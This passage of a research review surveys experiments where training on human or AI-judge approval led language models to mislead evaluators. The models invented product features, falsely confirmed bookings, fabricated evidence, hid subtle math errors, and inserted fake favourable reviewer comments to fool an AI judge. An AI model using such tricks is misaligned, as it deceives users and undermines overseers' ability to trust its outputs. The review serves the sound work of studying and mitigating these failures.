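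The researchers replied that they did not reward deception explicitly, train the model on deceptive examples or prompt it to deceive. They argue that an exploitable reward does not make the outcome intentional, because reward models trained on human preferences are exploitable too. They still call the outcome unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree and that others may draw the line elsewhere.

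They also describe the study as a "model organism", meaning a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. By that account, they designed the reward's flaws but not the behaviour that followed. This is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which presents the effect as emerging from "standard, innocuous practices". Its readers would have expected a reward with the ordinary weaknesses of human feedback.

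The critics' classification also has a problem, because if the missing text was a bug, as they believe, nobody intended it or the sophistry it caused. Their real complaint is that the conditions were unusual, which is separate from intent. An accidental fault can produce misleading answers that nobody wanted and still be weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does the same.

How much the result raises concern about ordinary RLHF depends mainly on whether a competent developer would create similar conditions. A competent developer probably would not do so in question answering, at least not with a fault this severe. In programming, a reward based on a few simple tests is much closer to something a developer might use.

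### How much of the human evidence remains

The critique does not change the finding that evaluators, even with the passage available, found the trained model's arguments for the same wrong options more convincing. The missing text helps explain why training had this effect, and it limits the conclusion to training in which the reward can't be based on checking an answer against its source.

The critics also argue that a model must exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, so if the re-run eliminated the first kind of exploitation, it probably eliminated the second too. That again depends on what counts as exploitation. A policy can raise its reward partly by being right more often and partly by making its remaining mistakes more persuasive. Its accuracy would then rise, as it did in the re-run, but evaluators might catch a smaller share of its wrong answers.

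Suppose evaluators had accepted the re-run's wrong answers at the rates Wen and colleagues measured with the Chatbot Arena reward, 46.7% before training and 70.2% after. As accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the number of wrong answers they accepted would have fallen from about 24 to about 20 per 100 answers, even though they would have been much more likely to accept each wrong one. Nobody has measured the actual rates for this model, which could be far lower now that the reward model can check the story.

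Results from the task-specific reward deserve the most caution. This reward produced the largest rise in evaluation errors and had the most serious faults, because the reward model had no access to the passage during training or scoring. The critics did not re-run this setting, but they see no reason it would avoid the same problems. The critique affects the programming result least, though that result comes from only ten students.

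Models have also learned to mislead their evaluators in experiments where no text was missing, so the missing text cannot be the whole explanation. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The model being trained saw the whole problem, and the judge saw the problem and the written solution. Accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined while the judge's approval kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The judge was an AI, so the experiment does not show that people would have made the same mistakes.

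Chandna and colleagues consider it clearly true, in theory and in practice, that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and they cite production systems trained on user feedback. But they have doubts about the case of standard RLHF, which relies on paid raters, and they think the faults probably inflated the effect a great deal.

Researchers still cite the original result. Before the critique appeared, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) used the Chatbot Arena figures as an example of a model exploiting human biases through a flawed reward. The critics re-ran this setting, and the missing story is now at least as good an explanation for the lack of improvement in correctness. Nearly a year after the critique, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes the experiment as the closest earlier result to its own subject. It also relies on the finding that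 a probe trained on intended sophistry failed to detect the unintended kind. That finding came from the programming model, so the faults in the question-answering experiment do not affect it.

No one appears to have repeated the human evaluation with full stories. Researchers would need to show evaluators the re-run model's answers from before and after training, give them the passage and the same three minutes, and compare how many wrong answers they accepted from each version. The original study took 150 hours of human work for all its settings, so testing only this setting would take considerably less.

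## Other experiments that train models to please people or AI judges

The faults in Wen and colleagues' training setup would matter less if experiments with different tasks and different weaknesses produced the same pattern. Several research groups have trained models to win approval or agreement and then checked whether the models' statements were true. In most of these experiments a language model supplied the approval, and often one also did the final judging, so the results are limited evidence about people.

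### A mathematics model and a weaker AI judge

In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a policy learned to write wrong solutions that a weaker AI judge accepted. The problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The policy was comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. The researchers used the right answers only for measurement.

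The judge solved about 67% of the problems on its own. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that, soon passed it, and reached 72.6% before declining.

The researchers tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the gold labels using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if they always match and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to correctness. In the worked example with 100 answers, the coefficient falls from 0.41 to 0.21 when wrong answers become more convincing. It also falls, to 0.31, when the model really improves and the evaluators judge as before, because the mix of right and wrong answers has changed.

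A falling coefficient is therefore ambiguous while accuracy is rising. In this experiment, however, the coefficient kept falling after accuracy had peaked. If the judge had stayed equally good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, a drop in accuracy from 73% towards 50% would have raised the coefficient slightly, so the judge must have become worse at telling them apart.

The policy inserted favourable comments into its solutions that imitated the judge or another reviewer, a crude trick that would probably not fool a mathematician. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The solutions also used authoritative language, skipped steps and sometimes declared the problem itself flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

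Two of the additional experiments are more directly relevant to RLHF. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions, much as human raters do. The policy learned to exploit these comparisons faster than it had exploited verdicts on single solutions, although the researchers had hoped that seeing a correct solution would make a wrong one easier to reject.

The other experiment used only a fifth of the training problems. A model trained on whether its answers were correct did much worse on new problems than on the training problems. The model trained on the judge's verdicts had a smaller gap in reward between the two sets. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary little between questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model could learn a persuasive trick from a few questions and use it on many others.

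### Training the model against a critic

Kenton and colleagues also tested debate as a remedy. The same policy, with a different prompt, read each solution and wrote a critique, and the judge read both before giving its verdicts. If the solver received a reward of $r$, the critic received $1 - r$, so one's reward could rise only if the other's fell. Training improved the policy in both roles at once.

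Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without a critic. Training directly on whether answers were correct reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this figure is too high because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence.

The critic was more useful after the peak, when it kept accuracy close to its highest level and the judge reliable for much longer. The peak figures don't show this benefit, which matters because the researchers needed gold labels to find each peak. A developer without them would not know when to stop and could easily train past the best point.

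The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the policy learned to exploit this judge faster. A critique helped, and a critique followed by a rebuttal from the solver helped more. With both, accuracy was nearly the same as with the normal judge and a critique alone. The rebuttal had not helped the normal judge.

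The arguments were often dishonest. Against the weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. The solver replied in bold type and capital letters. The judge still did better with these exchanges than without them, perhaps because they directed it back to the mathematics.

Debate also needed a limit on the length of critiques. In early runs without one, critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. The judge must therefore have been rejecting many correct solutions. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that without a similar restriction, debate training will by default teach models to exploit the judge.

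The critic's usual prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely did, despite the prompt, because conceding that a solution was correct earned it less reward. A critic with a more adversarial prompt ended up behaving the same way.

### Immediate ratings and hindsight ratings

In ordinary use, evaluators often have to rate an answer before they find out whether it was right. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *RLHS* with a shopping assistant. A customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can buy one of three products or nothing. The assistant can see a table of each product's features, but the customer has to ask the assistant about them.

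A customer who rates the conversation immediately is rating how they expect the purchase to turn out, and the assistant's claims have shaped that expectation. The assistant can therefore earn a higher rating by raising expectations. In Liang and colleagues' alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the evaluator sees a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving a rating. That outcome is based on the product's real features, so the assistant cannot improve it by exaggerating.

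The researchers used Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters to play the customer and choose between responses. They trained two much smaller Llama models on 10,000 of these comparisons for each task. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0.

Training on immediate ratings made the simulated customers steadily more satisfied, but their purchases got worse until the average purchase score was negative. The assistant trained this way claimed, for example, that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on hindsight ratings raised both satisfaction and purchase scores. Results were similar for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

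They then recruited 200 people to use the assistants in ten shopping scenarios. Half used the assistant trained on immediate ratings and half the one trained on hindsight ratings. Each person rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product had the required feature. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
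|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' initial ratings were nearly identical, so a developer relying on them could not have told the assistants apart. Among users of the first assistant, the initial rating did not correlate significantly with how good the purchase was. Their average score of −0.16 means that at least 16% of them bought a product without the feature they needed, since only those purchases score below zero.

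This is good evidence that real people can be satisfied with false advice from a model trained on immediate approval. It does not show how much that training changed their judgments, because nobody in the human study used the assistant from before training. That comparison comes only from the simulated customers.

### Claims that ignored what the assistant could see

In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the same group looked more closely at what the trained assistants said. They used the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, which is speech produced with indifference to its truth. They made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios. The table showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted in one version, showed that it lacked the feature in another, and left this blank in the third.

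| What the table showed | Assistant claimed the feature was present, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Across the three versions, the share of answers that reported the table correctly fell from about 71% to 44%. Unlike Wen and colleagues' question-answering model, this assistant had been given the relevant information whenever it described an absent feature as present.

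The researchers also tested whether the assistant's claims still matched its own estimate of the truth. They asked it directly, as a multiple-choice question, whether a statement was true, and took the probability $p$ that it gave to "true". They compared this with $y$, which is 1 if the assistant claimed the statement was true when advising a customer and 0 if it claimed it was false. Their "Bullshit Index" is

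$$1 - |\text{correlation}(p, y)|$$

An index near 1 means the model's claims are almost unrelated to its estimates. A consistent liar would score near 0, because its claims would reliably be the opposite of its estimates. Training raised the index by 0.285, so the assistant had not simply become confused about the products, if multiple-choice probabilities fairly measure what a model represents as true.

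Satisfaction rose at the same time. More than 80% of the trained assistant's answers received the top rating of 5, which the researchers report as a 48% increase. These ratings appear to come from a simulated evaluator, as in the group's earlier experiments. An AI judge classified the assistant's claims.

The AI judge also looked for subtler kinds of misleading language. On the shopping task, paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, became 57.8% more frequent, and unsupported claims became 55.6% more frequent. Paltering was also more strongly associated with bad purchases after training. On two broader sets of questions, the increases were much smaller, roughly 4 to 10%.

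Liang and colleagues compared the AI judge's labels with people's in two studies, with 1,200 and 300 participants. The judge matched the majority's label in 70–90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of people agreed. But people agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, so the figures for paltering and similar categories are uncertain. The figures in the table above are more certain because the judge only had to identify what the assistant had claimed, and the truth was already known.

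### Earlier work on feedback from users

Developers can also train models on feedback from a product's users, such as a thumbs-up, which is free to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, were among the first to test what effects this could have. They simulated all the users with language models and designed the situations so that harmful or dishonest answers would often earn good ratings.

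In one task, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Mentioning the error tended to earn a bad rating. After training, the assistant falsely told users that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had another model remove problematic conversations from the training data. This stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel given the weather.

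In a second task, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful habits, and only some rewarded it for encouraging the habit. Even when only 2% of all users did so, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged the habit only with them.

Williams and colleagues point out that this kind of targeting is harder with paid raters, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer. It can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Their experiments show what a model could learn if users gave feedback like this, but not how often real users do so.

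### Rewarding a change of mind

Rewarding a model only for changing what someone believes is an extreme case of rewarding approval. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, models played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court, and a larger model played a juror. The prosecutor was supposed to rely on a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count claims the list did not support.

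The stubborn juror began each case 10% confident that the jury should convict. A prosecutor model with 4 billion parameters raised this confidence by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 points after training, to about 96% regardless of the strength of the case. The increase in fabricated claims described earlier came from these trials. The trained prosecutor also fabricated more when selling a house and giving nutrition advice, two tasks it had not trained on.

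Some legitimate methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in belief. The reward did not distinguish these methods from fabrication, so training could reinforce whichever worked.

The researchers checked whether the prosecutors could recognise their own fabrications. As training went on, the models became worse at identifying the same invented claims, especially when asked in the middle of a trial. Teaching the models to detect fabrications almost perfectly did little to reduce their use of misleading or coercive tactics. A direct penalty for each such tactic cut their use by more than half, but the models' persuasiveness also improved much less. The penalty reduced threats and pressure more than it reduced false statements.

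The same AI model played the juror and counted the fabrications, so in both roles it could have missed false claims that looked plausible to it.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations in which British adults discussed a political issue with an AI and reported their opinion before and after. In new conversations with real people, two Llama models generated at least twelve replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

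This selection moved people's opinions by an extra 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. An AI with web search judged the claims, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The method did not train the model that wrote the replies, so the results show only the effect of mild pressure towards persuasion. It also increased persuasiveness much less for models from the leading AI companies, perhaps because their replies vary less and the reward model has fewer distinct replies to choose from.

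The amount of information may have persuaded people, rather than the false claims in it. The most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims, counting both accurate and inaccurate ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims may therefore have been a by-product of producing so much information. Anyone who relied on them would have been misled either way, but if they were a by-product, counting a model's claims might be as useful as looking for deceptive wording.

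### Advocates that persuaded more without increasing errors

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports a result that appears to conflict with the others. The experiment used questions from *QuALITY*, the collection of reading questions that Wen and colleagues also used. In a setup called "consultancy", a Llama model with 8 billion parameters read the whole story and argued for an assigned answer, which was correct half the time. The judge could see only the passages of the story that the model quoted.

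The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained further on human verdicts from earlier debate experiments, partly because the original model was too easily persuaded. It had sided with a lone advocate 72% of the time, even though only half of the assigned answers were correct.

Training made the advocate more persuasive, and the judge sided with it in 50% of cases instead of 36%, but the judge's accuracy did not change. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, evaluators made more mistakes overall after training.

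The two results are closer on false positives. Correct answers always made up half of those assigned, so the judge's errors can be estimated from the published figures. If its accuracy stayed at 68%, the average over all of training, then the share of correct answers it accepted rose from about 54% to 68%, and the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from about 18% to 32%. On this estimate, it accepted more wrong answers but also equally many more correct ones.

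Whether that counts as harm depends on which mistakes matter most. The judge was too suspicious of this advocate at first, so some of the rise corrected that bias. But for someone who acts on accepted answers, the share that were wrong would still have risen from about 25% to 32%.

Arnesen and colleagues also trained models to debate, with one arguing for the correct answer and the other for a wrong one. This raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, even though the reward used no gold labels. Debate's advantage over a lone advocate seems to come mostly from the judge hearing both sides. Averaged over training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debates and 75% of the time with two arguments written independently, so the debaters' attempts to refute each other added little.

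After training, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while lone advocates quoted less, though that trend was barely significant. Nearly everything the trained lone advocates quoted in their second speech, they had already quoted in their first.

### From AI judges to people

Arnesen and colleagues also showed the arguments to a second AI judge, GPT-4o, which was not used in training. The two judges agreed closely on which versions of the debater were more persuasive (a correlation of 0.98), but much less on which versions of the lone advocate were (0.51). Some of what the advocates had learned worked mainly on the judge they had trained against, and tricks that don't work on a second AI model from the same company may well not work on people either.

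People and AI models also find different things persuasive. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes their mind. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other hadn't. Eight AI models judged whether each reply would change the poster's view, and they were wrong 41–46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' judgments matched one another much more than they matched the posters'.

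People were more likely to be persuaded by replies that raised new points or sounded confident. Replies that stayed close to the original post did better with the models, and confident language had no significant effect on them. Confident wording is one of the tricks that researchers worry RLHF will teach, and an experiment with an AI judge could miss it. But predicting whether one stranger will change another's mind is hard for anyone, so a second person might not have matched the posters' reactions very well either.

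The experiments with AI judges therefore support the fairly general claim that a policy trained for long enough against a fixed evaluator tends to find the errors that evaluator makes consistently. Human raters also make consistent errors, but these experiments cannot show which ones a policy would find, how quickly, or how often people would be fooled. A frozen judge also responds to a given trick with the same error every time, whereas a person who has seen the trick repeatedly may start to notice it.

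Kenton and colleagues' findings apply directly to developers who already use AI judges for the training reward, without any assumption about people. Their setup also resembles a company using an older model to supervise a newer one, because the judge and policy were closely related models.

There is less evidence from people. Liang and colleagues' shopping study had human participants, but the training feedback came from a model. Hackenburg and colleagues used people both as participants and to provide the training feedback, but they studied political opinions, which have no correct answer to check against.

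| Experiment | Who supplied the reward | Who did the final judging | Gold labels | What happened to correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, no critic | A weaker AI judge | The same AI judge | Yes, for measurement only | Accuracy rose to 72.6%, then fell |
| Kenton and colleagues, with critic | The same AI judge, after reading a critique | The same AI judge | Yes, for measurement only | Accuracy rose to 74.7% and stayed near that level |
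| Liang and colleagues, *RLHS*, immediate ratings | An AI model playing the customer | Simulated customers, then 200 people | Yes, the product table | Purchases got worse for simulated customers; people were not tested with the untrained model |
| Liang and colleagues, *Machine Bullshit* | An AI model playing the customer | Apparently a simulated evaluator for satisfaction; an AI judge for claims | Yes, the product table | Correct statements fell from about 71% to 44% |
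| Williams and colleagues | AI models playing users | AI models | Only for bookings, which always failed | False booking confirmations increased |
| *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* | An AI juror | The same AI model, as juror and auditor | None for the verdict; a fixed evidence list for claims | Fabricated claims rose from about one to more than six per trial |
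| Hackenburg and colleagues | A reward model fitted to people's changes of opinion | People for persuasion; an AI fact-checker for claims | None for opinions | Share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points |
| Arnesen and colleagues, lone advocate | An AI judge trained on human verdicts | The same AI judge | Yes, for measurement only | Half of the assigned answers were correct by design; judge accuracy did not change |
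| Arnesen and colleagues, debate | An AI judge trained on human verdicts | The same AI judge | Yes, for measurement only | One side was always correct by design; judge accuracy rose by 4 points |

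## Answers can become harder to check without training on ratings

In most of these experiments, the reward favoured answers that persuaded someone. Training can also make answers harder to follow without rewarding persuasion, and evaluators make more mistakes when an answer is hard to follow. Researchers use "legibility" to mean how easily an evaluator can tell from reading an answer whether it is correct.

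The evaluation error rate does not distinguish a convincing answer from a confusing one. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and evaluators initially accept 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Each of the three hypothetical changes in this table doubles their error rate.

| | Correct answers accepted | False positive rate | Approval rate | Evaluation error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
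| At the start | 80% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Answers harder to follow, evaluators often guess | 60% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Answers harder to follow, evaluators reject what is unclear | 40% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Wrong answers more convincing | 80% | 60% | 70% | 40% |

Wen and colleagues' evaluators did worse than guessing when the model was trained with the task-specific reward, and approval rose in all three settings. Both results are better explained by convincing answers than by confusing ones. The programs had also become harder to read, so both causes probably contributed to the programming result.

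### Right answers with unreadable working

OpenAI researchers showed that a reward for correctness can make answers harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems and rewarded it only for a correct final answer, without using human ratings or a reward model.

The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer. The reward did not favor readable solutions, and the penalty for diverging from the starting model was small.

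The researchers then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each stage. After dropping four contractors who did no better than chance, the researchers were left with 15,983 judgments. Contractors could reliably tell correct solutions from wrong ones when the solutions came from before training, but they were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in training. The paper shows their accuracy only in plots, but OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), gives the increase as "nearly twice as many errors".

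This is an increase in the overall error rate, so it could reflect any of the three changes in the table. Contractors may have accepted more wrong solutions, rejected more correct ones, or both.

Two features of the design may have exaggerated the increase. First, the researchers left out problems for which they had only correct or only wrong solutions. A more accurate model solves the easy problems every time, so its remaining problems may have been harder to judge. This cannot be the whole explanation, because people could still judge the solutions of another model in the study that also became more accurate. Second, the contractors had to assess the whole solution, but the gold label depended on the final answer. A contractor who rejected a right answer because the working made no sense would have counted as mistaken.

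A rise in evaluators' errors after training does not prove that human ratings caused it. Researchers also need to train the same model on correctness instead of human ratings and compare the results. Wen and colleagues did this and found that false positives rose much less.

### A small verifier and a prover with two roles

Kirchner and colleagues wanted to keep the gain in accuracy without losing legibility. They trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. They hoped that solutions a weak model could check would also be easier for people to check.

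Training ran in rounds, each with two stages:

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using a formula like the one for fitting a reward model. The labels came from known answers, not from human preferences.
2. The prover wrote new solutions to a separate set of problems, and the verifier scored them. A prompt assigned the prover one of two roles at random. In the "helpful" role it was supposed to solve the problem. In the "sneaky" role it was supposed to slip in a subtle flaw that changed the answer, without pointing it out.

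The prover's reward depended on its role, on whether the answer was correct, and on $V'$, the verifier's score minus the average score for the same problem and role.

| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a score above average | $+V'$ | $-V'$ |
| Wrong, with a score above average | $-V'$ | $+V'$ |
| Any solution with a score at or below average | $-1$ | $-1$ |

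The fixed penalty in the last row makes convincing the verifier more important than playing the assigned role. In the helpful role, for example, a wrong solution that scores slightly above average loses less than a correct one that scores slightly below average. The researchers also tried a reward that prioritised the role, but training went less well. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics.

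After each round, the researchers added the new solutions to the verifier's training data, including wrong ones it had accepted. They then retrained both models from their original state, so only the data carried over. This made a trick that worked in one round less likely to work in the next. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues kept the judge fixed during debate training and updated only the policy.

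### Completeness and soundness

The goal of the game is to produce a helpful prover and a verifier that together have two properties. Completeness means that the helpful prover always gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including any that a hostile prover of the same kind could write, so its false positive rate is zero.

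Kirchner and colleagues proved that these properties hold exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first, the prover chooses its best reply, and neither can then gain by changing. The proof assumes that the prover can produce any solution. Real models can't, so the researchers tested for weaker versions of both properties.

They measured soundness by training new sneaky provers against each verifier and counting the steps needed to find an exploit. That number generally rose with each round. After the first round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted every attack of up to 8,000 steps. Those with a thousandth remained vulnerable for several rounds.

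The verifier's size also affected the prover. With a verifier ten times smaller than in the main experiment, the prover produced repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover's answers were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself, though they had not tuned the training separately for each verifier size.

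### How well people judged the two provers

Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, they judged them about as well as solutions from the starting model, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. The verifier's improved ability to check solutions therefore seems to have carried over to people, who had played no part in the training.

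According to OpenAI, the method raised accuracy about half as much as training on correctness alone. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% with the method and 80% with training on correctness alone.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. OpenAI illustrates this with a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna is 9 but then gave 5 × 9 as 36. In the third round, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 instead of 3 × 3 = 9, and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications in the later solution are correct, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss the error.

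People also became worse at judging sneaky solutions as the rounds progressed, though they still labelled a fairly high share correctly. This supports an important step in the argument about RLHF, that a policy trained to fool a model can also fool people. The verifier was never trained on human verdicts, so the prover was not exploiting human mistakes that the verifier had copied.

The evidence for this step is weak, however, because it comes from a pilot study with only ten contractors, who had a minute for each solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that fatigue or practice may have affected the results. Fatigue could explain a decline in accuracy, while practice would have hidden part of any real decline.

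The researchers also deliberately trained the prover to deceive. They told it to do so, used known answers to reward it for being wrong, and gave the highest rewards to the most convincing errors. Wen and colleagues would call this intended sophistry. In ordinary RLHF, the policy is not told to deceive, and its reward does not favour wrong answers over equally convincing correct ones.

Another part of the same pilot was closer to RLHF, because the prover had no assigned role and its only reward was the verifier's score. In each round, the researchers trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20%, then used its solutions to improve the verifier. Contractors' accuracy did not differ significantly between the provers from three successive rounds. All three provers had already been trained on the verifier's score, so this comparison does not show whether that training made solutions more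 misleading. To test that, the same contractors would also need to judge the starting model's solutions.

### A separate model to rewrite the solution

The legibility tax may arise partly because a model often has to write out intermediate steps to reach an answer, and the same text also has to give the reader a clear argument for it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training one model to solve the problem and another to turn the first model's working into a readable solution.

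Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller models. They first trained a solver on correctness alone, then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier while keeping the solver's answers. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were right. Their version of the original method got only 22.3% right, perhaps partly because that model could not reason privately before writing its solution.

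The translated solutions became shorter and more structured, but nobody tested whether people found them easier to judge. About 43% of them had wrong answers, because the translator must keep the solver's answer. Rewriting these solutions could expose the mistakes or hide them. The reward penalises a wrong solution that convinces the verifier more than average. But with Kim and Lee's settings, a less convincing version is always penalised more, so training may still favour making wrong answers look sound.

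### Larger models that give more wrong answers

Evaluators can also accept more wrong answers because a model gives more of them. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues studied this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), using 32 models from OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's LLaMA series and the open BLOOM project. They compared "raw" models, which had only learned to predict text, with "shaped-up" ones, which were also trained to follow instructions. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting data.

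The researchers sorted about 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant (giving no real answer). Shaped-up models were right more often, but they also gave more wrong answers because they avoided far fewer questions. Much of the raw models' avoidance was text that did not address the question, so the drop in avoidance does not mean that training removed a tendency to respond "I don't know".

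In a hypothetical example, a raw model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and avoids 60. After further training, it answers 50 correctly and 40 wrongly, and avoids 10. If evaluators accept 30% of wrong answers in both cases, the number they accept doubles from 6 to 12. Their false positive rate stays the same because the wrong answers have not become more convincing or harder to follow.

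Zhou and colleagues also asked people, mostly non-experts, to judge whether responses were correct. According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*, participants typically mistook wrong answers for right ones 10 to 40% of the time. The wording suggests that this is the share of wrong answers they accepted, but it could also be a share of all responses. People made few such errors only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to verify. They could tell which questions were hard, but they did not reject more answers to them.

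The design can partly separate the effect of size from that of further training. LLaMA 2 came in three sizes, each with a raw version and a chat version built from it. The chat versions were trained on example answers and human preferences and also received safety training, so comparing each pair shows the combined effect of this training, not the effect of RLHF alone. BLOOM had six pairs, and its shaped-up versions were trained on many tasks with known answers but received no human feedback. Zhou and colleagues report the same general pattern for BLOOM, which suggests that models can give more wrong answers after further training even without RLHF. Among raw models, larger ones also gave more wrong answers than smaller ones.

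The researchers plotted human errors by question difficulty, not by model, so these results don't show how human errors varied with the kind of training, or whether people find a shaped-up model's wrong answers harder to spot.

### Can people follow reasoning models?

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. The models in them are several generations old, and Zhou and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering. (They later listed dozens of anecdotal examples of similar problems in newer models, including OpenAI's early reasoning models, but anecdotes cannot show how common such problems are.)

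Legibility has become more pressing because developers train reasoning models mainly with rewards for correct final answers. These models write a long "trace" of intermediate text before answering, and training on correctness does not guarantee that the trace is valid. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on traces swapped between unrelated mathematics problems still solved 82% of problems like those in their training, without ever producing a valid trace. A person who checked such a trace carefully would find faults in the working even when the answer was right.

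People find some reasoning traces hard to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed each of 100 people one of four kinds of explanation for answers to questions about overlapping events. When asked whether they could follow each step, participants rated traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 at 3.46 out of 5, summaries of those traces at 4.54, and short explanations generated by a program at 4.84. Yet the R1 traces were the most useful for training three of four smaller models. Participants did not have to find errors, so the scores do not measure how often they would have accepted a wrong answer.

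A trace can also seem clear but mislead readers about how the model used it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) gave 80 people traces for simple school mathematics problems. For each marked step, participants chose which of four earlier steps, if removed, would change it. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one trace, the step "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on an earlier remark about breaking the problem down rather than on the sentence that gave the distance.

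This matters more for understanding how a model reached its answer than for checking the answer, since a reader can verify a proof without knowing how its author found it.

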